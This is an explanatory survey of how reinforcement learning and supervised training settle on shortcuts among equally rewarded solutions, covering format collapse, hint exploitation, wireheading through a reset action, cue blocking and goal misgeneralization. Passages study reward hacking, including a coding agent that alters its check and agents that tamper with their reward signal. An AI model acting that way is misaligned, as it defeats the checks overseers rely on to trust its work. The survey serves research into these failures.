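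Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, consider a system whose state is a list of numbers that a controller should bring to zero. The controller is a matrix $K$, which multiplies the state to give the control signal. If training starts the system from only a few states, infinitely many controllers achieve the lowest possible training cost. These controllers give the same control signals in the training states but differ arbitrarily in the directions that those states do not cover.

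The solution policy gradient finds depends on which states the system visits during training. For example, suppose a state has two coordinates and training always starts with the first at 1 and the second at 0. If the system never changes the second coordinate when left uncontrolled, training provides no information about how to control it, and a controller that starts at zero will still not respond to that coordinate when training ends. If the system instead swaps the two coordinates at each step, every training run passes through states in which the second is non-zero, so training adjusts the controller for those states too.

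Razin and colleagues prove that without enough exploration of this kind, the controller does not generalize to new starting states. They also construct a system in which it generalizes perfectly, and show that in randomly generated systems it usually generalizes partially. They find similar effects in experiments on non-linear systems with neural network controllers.

Among the tied controllers, the one with the smallest norm does nothing in the uncovered directions, and policy gradient often ends at a different one. In ordinary supervised learning with linear models, by contrast, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest norm. A theory of which shortcuts supervised networks learn may therefore not carry over to agents, whose own behaviour determines the situations they learn from.

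### The path of least resistance

Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this question in language models. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (2025), they argue that policy optimisation inherently favours the simplest behaviour that earns reward, sometimes even when something harder would earn much more.

They trained six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Yi families, on math, coding and logic problems. They used a variant of GRPO and two other policy-gradient methods, DAPO and REINFORCE++, to check that the effect did not depend on one algorithm.

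Developers often train models to write their reasoning between one pair of tags and their answer between another. In the comparison runs, a strict reward required this format. The free-format reward also accepted any alternation of thinking and answer blocks, or an answer block alone. A response earned 3 points for an accepted format and lost 4 otherwise. It earned another 3 points for a correct answer and lost 5 for a wrong one. The prompt allowed the models to think whenever they felt it appropriate. In every run, the model ended up writing only an answer block.

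A correct answer earns 6 points with or without a thinking block, but models trained with the free format were less accurate than those trained with the strict one in 21 of 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the largest Gemma model was 94.6 per cent accurate with the strict format and 86.4 per cent with the free one. If these figures held in training, a policy that always thought first would have averaged about 5.6 points under the free-format reward, while the policy that training produced averaged about 4.9.

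The two solutions had the same maximum reward, but training led to the answer block alone, which had a lower expected reward at the end of training than the thinking format. This is more surprising than if the two had earned the same on average. The answer block alone may have had the higher expected reward at the start. An untrained model that tries to write two blocks has more chances to get a tag wrong, and a format error lowers the reward by 7 points, almost as much as the 8 that separate a right answer from a wrong one. By the time the models could handle the longer format reliably, they might no longer have been trying it. Measuring how often each untrained model produced each format, and how often it then scored, would test this.

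It is also doubtful that the models stopped reasoning. The free-format reward restricts where the tags go but not the text between them, so a model can work through the problem inside the answer block. Sanyal and colleagues print three responses from a Qwen model trained this way. Two show working inside the answer block, and one of these starts by defining variables for the speeds of a ship and a river. The third gives only a number. "Answer only" is therefore a more accurate description of the tags than of the reasoning. Moving or shortening the reasoning may well have done harm, though, since the model got all three problems wrong.

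### Formats that nest and formats that exclude each other

In a second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues gave the same reward for three formats of increasing complexity. The easy one required the final answer in a box, as is standard in mathematical typesetting. The medium one also required the answer tags, and the hard one required both the thinking and the answer blocks.

The formats are nested, though, so a response in the hard format also satisfies the other two and earns all three rewards.

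| Format of the response | Total format reward if each format pays 1 | Total if they pay 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed answer only | 1 | 1 |
| Boxed answer inside answer tags | 2 | 3 |
| Thinking block, then boxed answer inside answer tags | 3 | 7 |

These totals exclude the 4-point penalty for each format that a response misses, and including it would widen the gaps. The hard format therefore earned the most reward of the three, so an agent that chose it would simply be maximising reward.

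The paper gives conflicting accounts of the result. According to its introduction, the agent never learned the hard format. In the results section, however, the reward for the easy format levels off after 200 to 300 steps, then the reward for the medium format rises, and the reward for the hard format rises last. This second account supports the claim that the agent learned the easier formats first, but not that it preferred them strongly enough to give up the larger reward.

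Part of the order was also inevitable, because every response in the hard format counts as a success for the medium and easy formats too, so the easy format's success rate can never be lower than the others'. Only the length of the delay is informative. It fits the learnability account, because boxed answers are common in the mathematical text that models learn from, while the full sequence of tags appears mostly in training of this kind.

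When the researchers set the rewards for the easy, medium and hard formats to 1, 2 and 4, the models still learned the easy format first. After about 150 to 200 steps, the medium and hard formats rose together. According to the paper's abstract, the collapse to a simple format persists even when the complex one has up to four times the weight. In this experiment, however, the weighting seems to have moved the hard format earlier in the order of learning.

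The third experiment comes closest to a real tie. The three formats were now mutually exclusive and earned the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain which one the models chose. The prompt explicitly asked for thinking followed by an answer. Every run ended with the easy format, and the rewards for the other two never rose from their starting level.

However, the easy format accepted any text that ended with the boxed answer, even a page of careful reasoning. The hard format required the answer block to begin immediately after the thinking block, so a response failed if there was even a single line break between them, which the strict reward in the first experiment allowed. The models probably started out producing the easy format far more often than the others. If so, softmax policy gradient's tendency to reinforce whichever format is most common at the start would explain the result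 without any further preference for simplicity.

### What the KL penalty changed

Sanyal and colleagues also compared two GRPO runs with the free-format reward, using KL penalties of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The run with the weaker penalty moved further from the reference policy and produced shorter responses, while the other stayed at a lower reward. In a separate run, divergence from the reference policy jumped around step 600, after which reward rose and responses became much shorter. The researchers conclude that the shortcut was not the solution closest to the starting policy, because reaching it took a large change.

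The comparison doesn't show that the shortcut lay further away, because a stronger penalty slows the growth of any newly rewarded behaviour, including the thinking format. To show it, one would need the divergence of a policy that earned its reward by thinking first, which neither run provides. In the four-rule calculation, an accepted format scores 7 points more than a rejected one, which gives a multiplier of $e^{23}$, or about ten billion, even at $\beta = 0.3$. The best policy under either penalty would therefore almost always use an accepted format, unless the starting policy practically never did. If the formula applies to these runs even roughly, the penalty affected how training proceeded, and the stricter run may just have needed more time.

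The experiments give good evidence, across several model families and algorithms, that training tends to favor a format the model can already produce. The evidence that training favors simpler formats regardless of familiarity is much weaker, because in every experiment the simplest format was probably also the most familiar. A decisive test would first train the model until it produced a complicated format more often than a simple one, and then reward both equally.

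### Making a loophole harder to use

Researchers can directly vary how easy a loophole is to learn by keeping it the same but adding work needed to exploit it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, using prompts that gave away the correct answer. In the simplest condition, the hint was the answer itself. In the others, the model had to recover the answer through one, two or three steps of calculation. For example, the hint for 12 might be 3 × 3 + 3. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

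With the direct hint, reward neared its maximum within a few training steps. Each additional calculation slowed learning, but all four curves still ended near a reward of 1. The problems were hard enough that the model was probably using the hints to earn that reward.

The exact calculation predicts this for a solution without a close rival. If solution 2 were the only way to earn reward in the earlier example, its lower starting probability would delay it, but its success rate would still eventually approach 100 per cent. It would take about 4.4 times as long as solution 1 to reach 50 per cent under softmax policy gradient, and about 1.6 times as long under natural policy gradient. The delay determines the outcome only when the agent first learns another solution that earns as much.

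Honest solving probably could not compete with the loophole in these runs, because the model could not solve the problems reliably. Following even a three-step hint earned more on average throughout training. The added difficulty would probably have mattered more on problems that the model could solve about as well as it could decode the hint. The experiment shows that making a loophole somewhat harder to use may only delay its use if the intended solution earns less reward at the model's current skill.

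### When training misses the better solution

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a case in which the best policy would both exploit a loophole and do the task, but training produced no policy that reliably did the task. The agents moved around small gridworlds. In the main one, DoorKey, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and they received a larger task reward the sooner they finished.

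They also received a satisfaction reward modelled on biological drives. Each agent had three needs, to explore, to grasp something and to open something, which grew over time and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The total drive $D$ was the sum of the squares of the needs, and the reward at each step was the amount by which $D$ fell. All three needs began at 0.5, so $D$ started at 0.75. Over an episode of $T$ steps, without discounting, the rewards add up to

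$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

The agent can therefore never collect more than 0.75 from its needs, and Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting. To test whether this type of bound makes the signal safe, he gave some agents an extra action that instantly reset all their needs to zero. Tampering with one's own reward signal like this is known as wireheading.

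Solving the task remained worthwhile even with the reset available. On each of 200 sampled layouts, a policy that used the reset once or twice and then solved the task had a discounted return of at least 1.46, about twice the most that any non-solving policy could earn. A good learner could therefore have combined the two solutions.

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Without the reset action, 71 of 80 runs learned DoorKey, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In a second gridworld, all 20 runs succeeded without the reset and none of 20 did with it. The unsuccessful agents earned about 0.7 in total, nearly all of it from their needs.

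These agents had not learned to focus on tampering either. Their policies remained close to random, and in some settings they pressed the reset less often than a uniformly random agent would. A random agent in this environment has seven actions, so it presses the reset about every seventh step, or some 91 times in a full episode, which is probably enough to keep its needs low. If so, the agents' starting policy could already earn almost all of the satisfaction reward, which made random resetting the easiest solution to learn.

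That alone doesn't explain why they failed to learn the rest, because they did find the goal. In the DoorKey runs with the reset, all but one of the 80 agents reached it at some point, half of them within about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had first begun to learn the task. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards from resetting drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, partly because the training software rescales the advantages in each batch. He did not test this explanation. He also tried only one strength for PPO's entropy bonus, which is a notable limitation because the failed policies were nearly as random as possible.

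Other results count against the simplest version of the account, in which the agent sticks with whatever it finds first. Without the reset action, some DoorKey agents learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly, since each pick-up relieved a need, though this earned much less than solving the task. Metoyer predicted that the habit formed before the agents had discovered the goal. To prevent it, he started some agents in the goal's room early in training so that they would find the goal first. He expected at most 4 of 20 to develop the habit, but 10 of 20 did, compared with 9 of 20 without the intervention. Early discovery seems to have mattered less than what the training updates reinforced afterwards.

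A small penalty for each reset got agents to solve DoorKey again, in 3 of 20 runs at a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 at 0.1. The penalty hardly affects the best policy, which uses at most one or two resets and can do without them. A nearly random policy, the easiest solution to learn, resets 91 times in a full episode. At 0.1 per reset, it loses about 9 in reward before discounting, far more than the 0.75 it could ever earn from the needs.

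## Choosing between cues that predict reward equally well

Metoyer's agents could press the reset or leave it alone, so an observer could count the presses to see which they chose. In ties like the one with the green tile, both solutions produce the same moves but differ in the cue that controls them. An observer can't distinguish them by counting moves, and neither gains a head start from being tried more often. Psychologists studied competition between cues in animals long before anyone trained a neural network by reward, and their best-known rule has implications for shortcuts.

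### Overshadowing and blocking

In a typical experiment, a light and a tone come on together and food follows. The animal could come to expect food because of the light, the tone or both. In 1972, the American psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how such expectations change. Each cue $i$ has an associative strength $V_i$, which is how much of the outcome the animal expects from that cue. After a trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

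$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the cue's salience (roughly, how noticeable it is), $\beta$ is a learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the strength that would fully predict the outcome. The sum covers all the cues present on the trial, so the bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected from all the cues together. The rule uses this same error to update the strength of every cue present.

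Let the light have a salience of 0.4 and the tone 0.1, with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1.

| Trial | Error on the trial | Light afterwards | Tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The tone would slowly have reached a strength of 1 on its own. When it is paired with the light, it stops at 0.2 because the light has removed most of the error. Psychologists call this overshadowing. Under the rule, cues that always appear together and start from zero divide the total strength in proportion to their salience.

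If the animal first learns about the light alone until its strength reaches 1, the light fully predicts the food. The error is then zero when the tone is added, so the tone gains no strength, however salient it is and however many trials follow. This effect is called blocking, and Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the late 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise showed little fear of a light that later accompanied the noise.

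### An agent with no error left

Reinforcement learning has its own versions of the prediction error. In the policy-gradient rule it is the return minus the baseline, $G - b$, and in GRPO it is the advantage. Both fall to zero once an agent reliably earns full reward. An agent that gets there by a shortcut has no error left to learn the intended solution from, even if the intended cue is visible in every episode.

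Blocking is complete only if the first cue already fully predicts the reward. If the light had a strength of 0.9 when the tone was introduced, the remaining 0.1 would be split four to one in the light's favor, and the tone would gain 0.02. A prediction error also reappears if the intended solution earns more than the shortcut did. In a neural network, the parameters that respond to a cue can also change for reasons other than prediction error, such as an entropy bonus or training on another task.

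The most important exception in practice occurs when one cue sometimes appears without the other. Suppose the green tile has a strength of 0.8 and the exit 0.2, with the same saliences as before, and that on one trial in a hundred the exit appears without the tile and reward still follows. On that trial the exit's strength rises by $0.1 \times 0.8$, to 0.28. The two cues together now predict too much reward, and the ordinary trials that follow remove the excess, mostly from the tile because it is more salient. The strengths settle at about 0.74 and 0.26. Each exit-only trial thus leads to an 8 per cent fall in the tile's strength, so the exit becomes the stronger cue after six of them, or about 600 trials in all. The original learning was practically complete after ten trials.

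An agent may need even longer. In Kamin's experiments the shock came whatever the rat did, but an agent has to act to get its reward. If it heads for the green tile and never finds the exit, it learns that green failed but not what would have worked.

The rule also takes salience as given. If the only evidence that a cue is salient is that the agent came to rely on it, salience can't explain why the agent did so. Predicting which cue the agent will rely on therefore requires measuring salience before the cues compete.

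### Equally valid cues in image classifiers

The first such measurements in neural networks came from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, generated small black-and-white images in three classes. A network could identify the class from either the overall pattern of pixels (spread out, bunched in the centre or bunched in the corner) or the number of plus signs and crosses among three symbols.

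After training on images with both cues, a network with one hidden layer classified 96 per cent of images correctly when only the pattern was present, but 33 per cent, which is chance, when only the symbols were present. The network could learn the symbols, and reached 100 per cent when trained on them alone, but this took an average of 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the pattern alone. Wolnitza and Dellen describe the pattern as the less abstract cue, but they define a cue's level of abstraction by the number of training iterations it requires. Their result therefore shows that the network relied on the cue it learned faster, but not whether abstraction was the reason.

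They then gave 23 per cent of the images a pattern from the wrong class. Now the network learned both cues, scoring 85 per cent on symbols alone and 77 per cent on patterns alone, much as the shared-error rule would suggest. The original network had misclassified about 2.5 per cent of images with both cues, but this small error did not lead it to learn the symbols, which predicted the class perfectly. Training stopped after about 46 passes, however, and the network might have learned the symbols with more.

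In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so that each cue alone gave the right label. For example, every red object might be a small square and every blue one a large triangle. The test images combined the cues in other ways. A network that had learned colour would give a red triangle the label for red objects, while one that had learned shape would give it the label for triangles.

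All three types of network in the experiment relied overwhelmingly on colour. Two performed at chance on every other cue, while the third also learned a little about size, shape and orientation. The preference for colour held across ten random initialisations, and when the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead. The researchers attribute this order to description length, arguing that networks more readily encode cues with short descriptions.

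Scimeca and colleagues also taught networks to use one of the less popular cues by training them on images in which only that cue was valid. They then perturbed the parameters at random and retrained the networks. After small perturbations the networks mostly kept their cue, but the larger the perturbation, the more they switched to colour. This shows that a network can keep a solution it would hardly ever have learned from scratch, as blocking would suggest.

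Neither experiment shows how much less reliable a cue can be and still be preferred. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two cues and made one more available by amplifying its signal. When both cues were 90 per cent predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they could prefer it even when it was less predictive. In images, making an object larger had the same effect as amplifying a cue's signal.

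Linear models showed relatively little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it, and extra layers increased it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is also linear. If neither cue is perfect and the two sometimes disagree, it eventually settles on the same strengths regardless of salience, which affects only the speed of learning. Salience therefore has a lasting effect in a linear learner only when there is an exact tie. The experiments by Hermann and colleagues suggest that deep networks are more susceptible to salience, because they can favor an easy cue over a better one even when plenty of error remains.

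A cue's availability also varies with the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased. A measurement from one training set may therefore not apply to another where the cue is more or less reliable.

### Goal misgeneralization

A reinforcement learning agent that follows the wrong cue can look like it is pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what earned reward in training.

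Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right and going for the coin earned the same return. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

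The coin still had some influence, since the trained agents missed it slightly less often than an agent that cannot see it and only bumps into it by chance. This resembles the tone that ends up with a strength of 0.2 rather than zero.

Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with an actor-critic method. The critic's estimates of future reward were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached it, the agent ran through and kept going right. The actor and critic had therefore learned different cues for the same reward, with the actor moving right and the critic valuing positions near the wall.

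The reason agents favored running right is less certain. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Running right is useful almost throughout a level, which fits this explanation, but they did not measure how quickly agents would learn either cue alone.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much better at going for it. Separating the cues took more variation in another game, a maze with cheese in the top right corner. Even when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around that corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Perhaps an agent that goes to the corner loses little reward because it is already close to the cheese.

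### Colour against shape in a thousand agents

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agents took the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials. This preference for colour over shape looks like the one found in image classifiers.

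Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first found that the software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, which cut training from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. They then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them over more than 10 million episodes.

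The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. Most of them still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this change, because the training object was neither red nor green.

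The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow consists of full red and full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only one of these channels. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
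| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that uses the green channel cannot see a red line, so it will go for the gem. If the line is green instead, the agent sees exactly what it saw in training and may well choose the line over the gem. An observer would say that the agent preferred colour in the first case and shape in the second, although it used the same cue both times.

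To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured green over red also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as expected if they relied on the green channel. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents in choosing between the gem and the red line, so the green channel explains much of this variation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, and may have learned something about shape.

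### Predicting a choice that varies with the seed

Two agents that differ only in their random seed have the same reward, environment and training algorithm. If they choose different cues, a theory based only on those three things cannot predict which cue an individual agent will choose. It can at best predict how often agents will choose each cue.

Such a distribution can still depend systematically on the environment. With textured backgrounds, agents favoured the gem over the red line much more strongly than over the green line, but the two preferences were much more similar with black backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures were unevenly distributed among the colour channels. If they are right, someone who had studied the backgrounds could have predicted which channel most agents would use, but not which agents would be exceptions.

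A simple model shows why some preferences appear in almost every run while others vary from run to run. Suppose one cue has an average advantage of $d$ over another, and each seed adds a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of $s$. Training then produces a preference for the first cue in 50 per cent of runs when $d = 0$, in 84 per cent when $d = s$ and in 98 per cent when $d = 2s$. Under this model, the consistent preference for colour in image classifiers would reflect a large advantage, and the even split between red and green would reflect an advantage near zero.

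Estimating the distribution takes many runs. If a quarter of all seeds led to a different choice, ten runs would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. Rarer choices are much harder to find. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If a choice occurs in one run out of 500, it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That is feasible for a tiny maze but not for a large model that its developers train once. They can test the model they have, but the results may not hold for a retrained version.

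The seed's influence might be partly predictable, because the initial network can be examined before training. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen, in which networks given two equally predictive features typically preferred the one that a linear model could more easily read from the untrained network. If the same is true of the maze agents, how strongly each untrained network responds to red and green might predict its later choice. This would be easy to test with the existing seeds.

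### When an easier game is harder for the agent

The mazes were built to contain ties between cues, but standard games can contain them by accident. In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height almost as well from the paddle as from the ball itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned to rely on the paddle. They played worse when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. The paddle is larger than the ball, so this fits the finding that networks prefer larger objects, although size may not be the reason.

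Maps of which pixels affect the agent's decisions would not have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. Delfosse and colleagues therefore test agents by changing the game. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 220 variations of 33 Atari games, made by altering each game's memory while the game runs. In one Pong variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In a variation of Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the cars stop.

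Most of the variations should make the game easier or leave it about as hard. About 130 people practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it, and their average performance rose in 13 of the games. The agents mostly got worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is good in Pong, where the change removes a specific cue. Elsewhere, a lower score could also mean that the agent can't handle an unfamiliar situation. An agent that has never seen a stationary car may respond badly to one even if it used no shortcut in training. To show that an agent uses a shortcut, a test has to identify the cue the agent is following, as the permeable wall test did in CoinRun.

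### Cues that trigger a web search

Language-model agents can form similar habits about which tools to use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, for which a web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which the model could run Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web index entry, to every factual question, so both the question and the cue predicted that searching would help.

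The probe test added the tag to mathematics problems. On the GSM8K school problems, the trained model searched the web on 40.1 per cent of problems with the tag and 0.9 per cent of those without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems the difference was 19.9 points. A model can make a useless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so a test that only checks answers could easily miss this behaviour.

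Yang and colleagues then tried the reverse, adding programming-related cues to the mathematics problems and testing whether those cues triggered Python on factual questions. They found little or no effect. They attribute the difference to competence. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while accuracy on mathematics barely changed. Training reinforces the use of a tool only when it leads to success, and without that reinforcement the model does not form a habit that a cue could trigger.

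The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues on factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The model probably associated a tag that suggests the web with searching before training started, which would make that tag more available than one that suggests code. The effect of competence is harder to isolate in this experiment because the model learned only one of the two tools well, so something else about search or Python could have caused the difference.

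In another set of runs, the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, and the researchers varied how reliably it indicated a search question.

| Share of cued training questions that were search questions | Extra searches on harder mathematics (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
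| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely vanished when the correlation fell below 80 per cent. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts no such threshold. The question itself always indicates the right tool, so the rule would eventually reduce the cue's strength to zero at any correlation below 100 per cent. Training lasted only 30 steps, which covered each question about twice, and this may explain why the shortcut survived at 80 and 90 per cent. The abrupt drop is harder to explain, but each row comes from a single training run with one cue. Results in the maze varied a lot between seeds, so the threshold could easily be less sharp, or lie elsewhere, in other runs.

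Yang and colleagues broke the tie in the reward by subtracting 0.5 for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. Extra searches fell to almost zero, and accuracy in mathematics did not drop. Since mathematics never required a search, this does not show whether the trained model still searched when it needed to.

### Training on situations that separate the goals

A designer who does not know which shortcut an agent will learn cannot penalise that shortcut directly, but can find training situations where the agent does badly and use more of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse a method that does this automatically.

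Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99 per cent of training levels and elsewhere in the rest. An agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese loses only 0.01 in expected return, so training can come within 0.01 of the best possible return and still produce an agent with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than training's margin of error, at least one policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

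Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the agent's expected regret $G$ is highest, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that keeps this worst case as low as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Against the agent that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, which would raise the agent's expected regret from 0.01 to 1. The paper proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

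Real adversaries only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one that keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly, and a more elaborate one that also edits stored levels to create new ones. With ordinary training in the cheese maze, agents went for the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent of levels separated the goals. With either adversary, 1 per cent was enough, and some versions succeeded with less. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough even with ordinary training. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

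The method did worse when the adversary estimated regret poorly. In one game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, while the separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The adversary normally estimates the best possible return on a level from the highest return that any attempt has achieved there. High returns were hard to achieve by chance when chests were scarce, so the adversary probably underestimated regret on the separating levels. The more elaborate adversary did worse than ordinary training. It did well when the researchers gave it the true best return, which they could calculate for these small mazes but designers would rarely know.

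The adversary also has to be able to reach levels that separate the goals. If no training level does, it can succeed only if its edits can create one. The reward must also be correct on those levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. The method is therefore limited to shortcuts that lose training reward on some level, such as heading for a green tile or a corner. A coding agent that can alter the check earns a reward of 1 on every problem, so its regret is always zero and the adversary can't use regret to choose between problems.

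## Simplicity, speed and the motives behind the same behaviour

Extra training problems cannot break some ties, such as the one involving the coding agent that alters the check. Other theories address these ties by comparing the solutions themselves. Their best-known claim is that training favours the solution with the shortest description among those that earn equal reward.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

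The description length of a solution is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given language, such as a programming language. A simplicity prior gives a solution with description length $L$ a weight of $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the chance of producing the description by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

Suppose "go to the green tile" takes 40 bits and "go to the exit" takes 50. The odds in favour of green are then

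$$\frac{2^{-40}}{2^{-50}} = 2^{10}$$

or 1,024 to 1. More training boards of the same kind would not change these odds.

Description length here means the length of the agent's rule, not of its output. A coding agent could follow the short rule "copy the expected outputs into a table" and still write very long programs. Description length also differs from policy complexity, which measures how much an agent's actions depend on its situation.

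### When speed and simplicity disagree

A short program can take a very long time to run, so a speed prior penalizes computation as well as length. In one version, doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length, so a program of length $L$ that runs for $t$ steps has a weight of $2^{-L}/t$.

Suppose training presents 64 situations, in each of which the agent chooses between two actions. A lookup table needs one bit for each situation plus, say, 40 bits of instructions for reading it, or 104 bits in total. A program that works out the right action from a general principle needs only 90 bits but runs for about a million steps.

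| | Lookup table | Short, slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 104 bits | 90 bits |
| Running time | $2^3$ steps | $2^{20}$ steps |
| Weight under the simplicity prior | $2^{-104}$ | $2^{-90}$ |
| Weight under the speed prior | $2^{-107}$ | $2^{-110}$ |

The simplicity prior favours the program by 16,384 to 1, while the speed prior favours the table by 8 to 1. A 65th situation would be a probe test, since the table has no entry for it. If training had presented 128 situations, the table would have grown to 168 bits and both priors would have favoured the program.

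Neither prior specifically favours the intended solution. The slow program could be what the designers wanted or an elaborate way of deceiving them. It is also unclear which prior suits a neural network. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a network can perform in a single pass, so its running time has a hard limit instead of a penalty that rises gradually.

### From random parameters to simple functions

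Nobody builds a simplicity prior into a network, so the claim that networks favour simple functions needs a mechanism. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) propose one in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many parameter settings produce the same function. If simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, a search through the parameters will tend to find simple functions first.

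They tested this with a small network that had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. This gives 128 possible inputs and so $2^{128}$ possible functions. If all of these were equally likely, ten billion random parameter settings would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. But some functions were far more likely than others, and every function that came up often was simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs considerably.

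The theory behind the experiment uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No program can compute this length in general, so researchers work with an approximation $\tilde{K}$. For a map that is itself simple, the probability that random parameters produce function $f$ satisfies

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

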